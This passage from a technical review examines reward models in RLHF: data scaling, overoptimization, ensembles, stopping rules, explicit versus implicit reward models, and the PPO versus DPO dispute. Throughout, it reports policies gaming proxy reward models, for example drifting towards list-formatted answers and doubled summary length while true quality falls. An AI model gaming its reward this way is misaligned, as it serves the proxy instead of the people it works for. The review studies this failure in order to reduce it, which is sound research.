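A developer should therefore increase the KL budget only logarithmically with the amount of data. Returns to data also diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used each of their proxies to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. Growth in proportion to M or √M is therefore very unlikely, but these results don't distinguish √(log M) from log M. Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M).

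Weighting each stored response in proportion to exp(r/β), which approximates the ideal policy without training one, gave similar results. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

These experiments test the role of M more directly than that of K. Because Aouad and colleagues chose the best number of samples or the best β for each proxy, they largely removed the effects of a fixed KL budget and of reward scale. Comparing reward models on the same stored responses, first at one fixed β and then at one fixed KL divergence, could measure the effect of scale with little compute.

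### What a fixed recipe leaves untested

Aouad and colleagues used the same one-epoch recipe for every dataset size, so proxies given more comparisons also trained for longer. The number of different prompts also increased, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest.

Tuning the training recipe for each dataset size could change the result. Training for several epochs might raise the scores of small datasets, which would make extra data look less valuable, while lowering the learning rate towards the end of training might help large datasets and make extra data look more valuable. Either change would probably alter the fitted slope, though the square-root-logarithmic shape might stay the same.

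The theory does not establish how much tuning could help, because it assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a reward model is useful because it can judge new responses. The closest equivalent in the theory is p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a simplified measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. A training setting that doubled p would have the same effect as doubling the data. If 2pM were 1,000, doubling p would raise the data limit on the gain by about 5 per cent. This figure is not an estimate for real training settings, because they can also change how well a reward model judges new responses to a familiar prompt.

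### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to ambiguous questions, and varied their accuracy by stopping training at different points. The relevance models trained for between 2 and 2,852 steps, and their accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent. The team then used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes against these reward models, and scored the results with separate ones.

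Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give more suitable rewards and keep training stable, while highly accurate ones can lead to overfitting. For relevance and factuality, differences in reward scale probably don't explain this result in a simple way. The listed settings fix the rewards at ±0.3 for relevance and ±0.5 for factuality, so further training of a critic could change how often the reward was positive but not its size.

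Scale is a more plausible explanation for completeness, where the critic gave a continuous score. The settings list a single mean and standard deviation for normalizing these scores. If all checkpoints shared these constants, the effective KL penalty was stronger for checkpoints with a narrower spread of scores. With the smallest policy, the best-performing completeness critic gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, and the policy trained with it moved further from the starting model. However, the reported variance seems to describe how the average reward changed during training, not how much the scores differed between responses to the same prompt.

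Chance could also account for much of the paradox, because the settings list only one random seed. If ten checkpoints of a critic were equally good for training policies, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. Across nine independent combinations of task and policy size, there would be a 39 per cent chance that it never came first. The actual combinations were not fully independent, because policies of different sizes shared the same critics. Repeating the policy training with the best and the most accurate checkpoints, using several new seeds, would show whether the difference is real.

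A broader explanation is that accuracy leaves out the spread of the scores. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Noam Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's responses to a prompt also affects how well it works in RLHF. A first-order calculation shows why. In a small update that raises each response's probability according to its score, the improvement in true quality is proportional to

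correlation between score and quality × spread of quality × spread of scores

When the spread of quality is 1, a reward model with a correlation of 0.9 and a spread of 0.2 gives a product of 0.18. A reward model with a correlation of 0.6 and a spread of 1 gives 0.6, so the policy initially improves more than three times as fast with this model, despite its poorer rankings.

If a training setting only enlarges the scores, normalizing them should remove its advantage. Score variance can also be low because a reward model that clearly separates the responses in a benchmark gives nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not make these responses easier to distinguish. An experiment should measure the spread of scores on the policy's own responses and compare the trained policies at equal KL divergence.

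### Benchmark scores and policy results

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results in best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance under best-of-16 sampling. The relationship with PPO performance was much weaker. To measure it, the researchers used PPO to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. These fall into four groups, and the table gives the range of scores in each.

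| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tulu base and Tulu data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two with a Tulu base and only Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a Llama Instruct base | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Some of the first group also used Skywork data. Within this group, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the best-of-16 result and −0.26 with the PPO result. With only nine reward models, −0.26 is indistinguishable from zero. A very poor reward model produced a poor policy, but above a benchmark score of about 50, higher scores made little difference to the PPO result.

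The two reward models trained at the highest learning rate had the lowest benchmark scores in this group but still led to good policies. Larger reward scores might have made up for their poorer rankings, though variation between runs could also explain the result.

The Llama Instruct group's results are harder to explain by chance. These reward models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses, yet PPO with them raised the policy's score from 54.1 to at most 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. They advise developers to reuse a successful training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the reward model it produced.

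The gap remained when β was lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325. This change is equivalent to multiplying the reward model's scores by 1.54, so the gap is unlikely to be caused by scores that were slightly too small. The scores could still have been several times too small, or they could have been too large, which would require a higher β to correct. Reporting the spread of each reward model's scores on the policy's responses would help to test these possibilities. If the scale of the scores is not the cause, the most likely explanation is that the rankings got worse as the policy moved away from its starting model.

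### Stopping the policy early

If the gold score rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, a developer can avoid the fall by stopping early enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not use the true reward. The paper represents a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, so the expected reward is the dot product of this list and a list of rewards.

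Suppose the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is at most θ. If an update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy vector, the proxy reward rises in proportion to cos φ, but in the worst case the true reward changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ). The true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, that is, if cos φ is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30 degrees, that is half the maximum. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not change the stopping point.

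Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. Without it, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. Much of this loss comes from stopping runs whose true reward would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if θ is too low, and nobody knows the right value for a language reward model, although comparison with expert judgements could give an estimate.

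A simpler rule is to stop training at a fixed KL divergence. Chen and colleagues, for example, stopped when it exceeded 20. This limit does not depend on the reward scale, whereas policies trained on larger scores may move further in a fixed number of steps.

The stopping point can also change which reward model seems best. Wang and colleagues ranked six edited reward models by how much each widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The ranking at about step 25 was nearly the reverse of the ranking near step 200, with a correlation of −0.77. A similar reversal occurred when all the reward models started with the same spread of scores, so differences in scale did not cause it. When they instead replaced the reward model with others trained on more data or from a different base model, the ranking stayed the same. A short run may therefore be enough to compare some reward models but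 give a misleading ranking of others.

When RLHF continues for several rounds, stopping one round too late can harm the next. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by just 0.02. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. Policies that started the next round from an overoptimized policy often failed to recover, even with a retrained reward model. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable, but it discarded any useful progress from earlier rounds.

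## Published disagreements and whether training settings explain them

Papers that reach different conclusions usually differ in their training settings, but also in many other ways. To show that a setting caused a disagreement, an experimenter has to change only that setting and find that one paper's result moves towards the other's. By this standard, experiments have shown that training settings explain part of the disagreement over PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). Settings may also explain the disagreements over reward-model ensembles and over the rewards that DPO learns, but this has not been shown.

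### Whether ensembles cure overoptimization

Ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, but only reduced it in those of Eisenstein and colleagues. The table lists the main differences between the two sets of experiments.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | T5, 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
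| Policy | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | T5 for summaries, PaLM 2 for dialogue |
| Labels | From a gold reward model, with none or a quarter flipped | From people, for the two preference tasks |
| Judge of the policy | The same gold reward model | A larger T5 reward model trained on the same data, and a prompted PaLM 2 |
| Differences between the five members | Starting head and data order | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed |
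| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ for the preference tasks |
| End of training | After five epochs | At the best validation checkpoint |
| Dropout | Not listed | 5 per cent |
| Penalty on pair sums | Not listed | Coefficient of 0.01 for the preference tasks |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 for summaries, 32 for dialogue |
| Policy training | 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

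Coste and colleagues combined the ensemble's scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the two more conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, even the conservative rules only reduced overoptimization. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy much worse.

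Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The next table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the original policy, according to the larger T5 model. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Task | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining run | Ensemble, different pretraining runs |
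|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The results were less favourable with reinforcement learning. The table below shows scores, again from the larger T5 model, for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. The KL penalty gets weaker from the top row to the bottom, so scores that fall down the table indicate overoptimization.

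| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Average of five, same pretraining run | Average of five, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All the members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. In three of the five runs with individual ensemble members, and in the run with the full ensemble, the share of dialogue answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.

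The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Coste and colleagues built ensembles whose members all shared a pretraining run, and both groups found that such ensembles alone did not eliminate overoptimization in reinforcement learning. They still disagree about whether adding a weak KL penalty is enough to eliminate it. Their KL coefficients are not comparable, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the reward scale.

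### Errors that averaging can remove

A simple model shows when an ensemble should help. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. Averaging five models leaves the shared error alone and divides the variance of the individual errors by five. If everything is normally distributed and true quality has a variance of 1, the gain in quality from best-of-n, as a share of the gain from a perfect reward model, is

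1/√(1 + shared variance + individual variance/M)

where M is the number of members.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of individual error | Gain with one model | Gain with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The single reward models in the three rows are equally good, but the ensemble improves the result by 25 per cent in the first row and only 2 per cent in the last. The number of epochs could explain why ensembles helped more in the Pythia experiments, if five epochs of training gave each Pythia model many errors of its own while early stopping left the T5 models with mainly shared errors.

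The details of the two training recipes make this less convincing. In the dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues had about 22,000 training comparisons and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 500 updates. With batches of 64, this warmup alone covered the data about one and a half times. The learning rates over the warmup sum to 0.025, while those over the five Pythia epochs, at 359 updates each, sum to at most 0.018. If both groups used an optimizer like AdamW, the weights of any T5 checkpoint from after the warmup could therefore have moved at least as far as those of the Pythia models, despite early stopping.

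Memorizing labels also does not necessarily make the models' errors differ. All five Pythia models trained on identical data, including the same flipped labels, so an ensemble could average five copies of the same memorized mistake, although its members might still generalize differently from it. Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict which reward models would lead to overoptimization. With clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not. Because these models differed only in their seeds, this is direct evidence that their errors differ, but it does not show that the fifth epoch caused those errors.

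Differences in policy training might also explain the disagreement. The T5 experiments used a policy learning rate five times as high as Coste and colleagues used and trained for nearly seven times as many steps, which could push a policy much further into unfamiliar responses. However, when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, their ensembles remained stable.

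Two other causes have direct support. Changing the ensemble's pretraining seeds improved its results with the same fine-tuning recipe, and measured overoptimization was higher with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the larger T5 model. Reward-model training settings remain a possible cause. An experimenter could test them by saving the Pythia models after each epoch, building an ensemble from each epoch's checkpoints, and checking whether its advantage over a single model grows over training.

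### Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit score for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where π is the trained policy and π_ref is the model it started from. With β = 0.03, a response that has become 20 times more probable scores 0.09. An explicit reward model has the usual scalar head. Both kinds can use the same base model, data and Bradley–Terry loss.

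Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on three preference datasets and tested each on data from the other sources. The table shows per cent accuracy, averaged over the three training sets.

| Base model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
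| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

Implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit models were 2.8 points more accurate on average on unfamiliar data. The kind that did better on familiar data could also do worse on unfamiliar data. When trained on Anthropic's HH data, the implicit Gemma 7B model was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit one on held-out HH pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on other data.

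Unequal tuning is unlikely to have caused this gap, because the implicit model was tuned over more settings. For the explicit model, Lin and colleagues tried three learning rates and three numbers of epochs, or nine combinations. For the implicit model, they also tried three values of β, for 27 combinations. They settled on one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the explicit models and two epochs at 10⁻⁶ for the implicit ones.

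However, the search selected settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the experiments then used those settings for every dataset. For Gemma 7B, the reported accuracies ranged only from 80.0 to 81.4 per cent for the explicit model and from 78.1 to 80.5 per cent for the implicit one. Settings with such similar accuracy on familiar data could still differ more on unfamiliar data, which the sweep did not measure.

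Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, matched the training settings more closely. They trained both kinds of reward model using Adam with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, on six base models with three seeds each. Both kinds ranked more than 99 per cent of the training pairs correctly. The table shows their average percentage accuracy on new data.

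| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

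The explicit models performed better when the wording changed, while the implicit ones did as well or better on average when the subject changed. In a smaller experiment, models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement. When the replies were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked about 98 per cent incorrectly.

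### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference with a case in which every response is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed. The output layer has one row of weights for each token. If the training data always ranks "yes" above "no", the Bradley–Terry gradient changes only those two rows. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the implicit margin between them stays at zero and accuracy is no better than guessing. An explicit reward model can do better because its head scores the hidden state after the response. If the hidden states for "yes" and "certainly" are similar, raising the score of one during training also raises the score of the other.

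Their theorem assumes gradient descent, but switching to Adam would not help here, because weights whose gradient is always zero do not move under Adam either. AdamW's weight decay would move them slightly. If it shrank every row by a fraction δ, the margin between two unseen tokens a and b would become

−β·δ·(log π_ref(a|x) − log π_ref(b|x))

The implicit reward would then favour whichever token the original model assigned a lower probability. The effect is tiny, and training a full network also changes the hidden states, which would normally outweigh it. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so in this special case even very weak decay would determine every ranking.

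An experiment by Razin and colleagues is evidence against another explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model never produced a correct route, yet it recognized correct routes in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit model.

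### Where the two comparisons conflict

The results conflict most clearly on RewardBench's mathematics and coding questions, even though both groups trained on UltraFeedback. For Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues report 83.0 per cent for the explicit model and 71.7 for the implicit one on the reasoning category, which combines the two subjects. Averaging the mathematics and coding results from Razin and colleagues gives 63.4 per cent for the explicit models and 78.4 for the implicit ones.

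| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs from UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Base models | Gemma 2B for this result | Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Epochs | One for explicit, two for implicit | Five for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for explicit, 10⁻⁶ for implicit | 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β for the implicit model | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Test questions | The full reasoning category | 200 from each subject, without long examples |

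Most of the reversal comes from the explicit models, whose accuracy differs by about 20 points between the papers, compared with about 7 for the implicit models. An explicit reward model has to learn its reward head from the preference data, so 2,000 pairs may be too few for it to generalize well to unfamiliar subjects. It could also have memorized the pairs during five passes over such a small dataset. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the large dataset always came with short training and the small one with long training.

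Razin and colleagues varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.005 to 0.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, explicit models handled new wording better at every setting, and implicit models did as well or better on new subjects. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain implicit models' sensitivity to wording. The number of epochs may still explain the conflicting results on mathematics and code. Training both kinds of model for one and five epochs on 2,000 and 100,000 pairs would show whether the number of epochs or the number of pairs matters more.

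The first paper's results on other subjects are also mixed. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit model scored 60.1 per cent on RewardBench and the explicit one 56.3. Training on HH or UltraFeedback with the same recipe reversed the ranking, and the explicit model led by 6 to 7 points.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports 55.4 per cent for a released DPO model and 64.7 per cent for an explicit Skywork reward model, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. The two models had different training data, which makes the cause of the gap unclear. Scores also vary between explicit models, with a later Skywork release on the same base scoring 68.0 per cent, more than 3 points above the earlier one.

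The implicit reward model's weaker generalization can affect a policy trained on its labels. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label a policy's new responses, then trained the policy further with DPO. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 per cent with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit model's.

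### Whether PPO is better than DPO

The dispute over PPO and DPO is about which method trains the better policy. DPO matched or beat PPO in early published comparisons and led many academic benchmarks, even though developers had used PPO for products such as ChatGPT. Xu, Fu and colleagues then found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming.

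The methods differ in more than their loss functions.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses used in training | Fixed preference pairs | New responses from the current policy |
| Prompts | Only those with labelled pairs | Any suitable prompts |
| Source of the reward | Implicit in the policy | A separate reward model, or an automatic check |
| Control of policy movement | Acts on responses in the dataset | Acts on the policy's own responses |
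| Extra settings | β | Reward-model settings, value model, KL penalty, advantage normalization and others |

Xu and colleagues tested PPO's components separately and found that three changes mattered: normalizing the advantages, using large batches and updating the reference model to follow the policy. An advantage is the difference between a response's actual reward and the value model's prediction. Normalizing advantages keeps the policy's updates at a similar size when the reward scale changes, and large batches make their direction less noisy.

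The third change moves the KL penalty's reference model a small step towards the policy at each update, instead of keeping it fixed at the starting model. If each step covers 1 per cent of the distance and the policy drifts steadily, the reference lags the policy by about 100 updates. The penalty then mainly limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it ends up from the starting model.

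These tests show that differences in implementation and training settings cause some of the variation in PPO's performance. A poorly configured PPO can lose a comparison that a better-configured one would win. The tests do not show that DPO had equally good settings. They also concern policy training, and none of them tests whether the reward model's own learning rate or number of epochs affects the ranking of PPO and DPO.

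Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a more basic weakness. Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. A policy that produces A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on A and B. PPO's KL penalty would rule out this policy, since the starting model never produces C.

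The example shows that DPO's loss permits such a policy, but not that training would produce it. In the simplest policy, each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that determines its probability. Training on the comparison raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. If C's probability starts at zero, it stays at zero. A more realistic example uses a different starting point, with β = 0.1.

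| Change in A's and B's logits | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.437 |

C first gains some of the probability that B loses, then loses it to A. The probability DPO gives an unseen response can therefore depend on when training stops. Gradient descent and Adam follow the same path here, because the two gradients are always equal and opposite. In a real network the responses share weights, so C's logit can change as well. Xu and colleagues found one case, in a small neural network, where DPO raised the probability of an unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

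Xu and colleagues also found that, on a safety dataset, DPO did better when the preference pairs were closer to the responses the model would write. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods while changing the data, reward model and prompts separately. PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. PPO may be the better method when its settings are good, but these results suggest that a developer with poor preference data would usually gain more by replacing the data than by switching from DPO to PPO.

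### Precedents from other fields

Other areas of machine learning have had similar disputes, and some reported advantages shrank once researchers made the comparisons fairer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed enough to look like a real difference between two algorithms. Different implementations of the same algorithm also gave very different results.

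In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues tested the claim that PPO outperforms an older method, TRPO, because of how it limits each policy update. PPO's standard code also included details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The researchers removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO, and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

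The closest precedent for out-of-distribution accuracy is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz. They tested methods meant to improve image classifiers' accuracy on new kinds of image, and gave every method the same search over training settings. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because choosing them on the test data gives an unrealistic result.

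*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reached a related conclusion about mathematical reasoning. Reported gains from reinforcement learning often became small when the researchers evaluated all the models in the same way, without changing how they were trained. Some tests had only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raised the score by 3.3 percentage points.

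These precedents are a reason to doubt small advantages reported in the reward-model literature, but they do not establish that equal tuning would remove any particular one. For example, the explicit reward models trained by Lin and colleagues outperformed the implicit ones even though the implicit ones were given a larger hyperparameter search.

### The case for data, base model and evaluation

Other differences between papers have larger measured effects than most reasonable changes in training settings. Changing the base model or preference data can shift a reward model's benchmark score by 3 to 10 points, while a second epoch at a suitable learning rate typically adds at most about 3. In the ensemble dispute, changing the pretraining seed or the judge altered the results with the same fine-tuning recipe. In the comparison of explicit and implicit models, changing the training data reversed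 the ranking.

Badly chosen settings lowered scores by nearly 14 points in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but most researchers do some tuning and avoid such extremes. When two papers both use reasonable settings, differences in data and base models are usually the better first explanation for a gap of more than a few points.

A strict ranking of causes would be misleading, because when the training settings are the same for every dataset, a difference that appears to come from the data can partly reflect how well those settings suit each dataset. The disagreement over RewardBench's mathematics and coding questions may be an example. To separate the two effects, an experimenter should report results both with settings tuned for each dataset and with settings held fixed.

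### What papers report about their settings

Readers often can't check these explanations because the training settings are incompletely reported. The four papers in the first two disputes all give the learning rate of their explicit reward models, but they report other settings unevenly, as the table shows.

| Setting | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
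|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Not listed | Not listed | Library default | Adam |
| Schedule | Not listed | Warmup, then constant | Library default | Not listed |
| Length of training | Five epochs | Best checkpoint, step not listed | One epoch | Five epochs |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 or 64 for preference tasks | Library default | 32 |
| Weight decay | Not listed | Not listed | Library default | Not listed |

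Four papers are too few to estimate how common these omissions are, but they include central evidence for both disputes. The unreported weight decay probably matters little at the usual strengths, but the unreported optimizer and schedule matter more because without them a reader cannot work out how far training could have moved the weights.

A stated value can also be ambiguous. Coste and colleagues list a batch size of 32, but 359 updates per epoch on 46,000 examples imply batches of about 128, so 32 may be the batch size on each of four processors. Lin and colleagues give the size of UltraFeedback as 340,000 in one place and about 100,000 in another, which changes the number of updates more than threefold. They also rely on library defaults, which adds uncertainty because defaults can change between versions and the total batch size depends on the number of processors.

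Released code can fill many of these gaps, and Razin and colleagues provide theirs. A paper that compares methods should also state how many settings the researchers tried for each method, which data they used to choose among those settings, and how many seeds they ran with the final choice. Lin and colleagues report all three, so a reader can rule out a smaller search as the reason their implicit reward models did worse.
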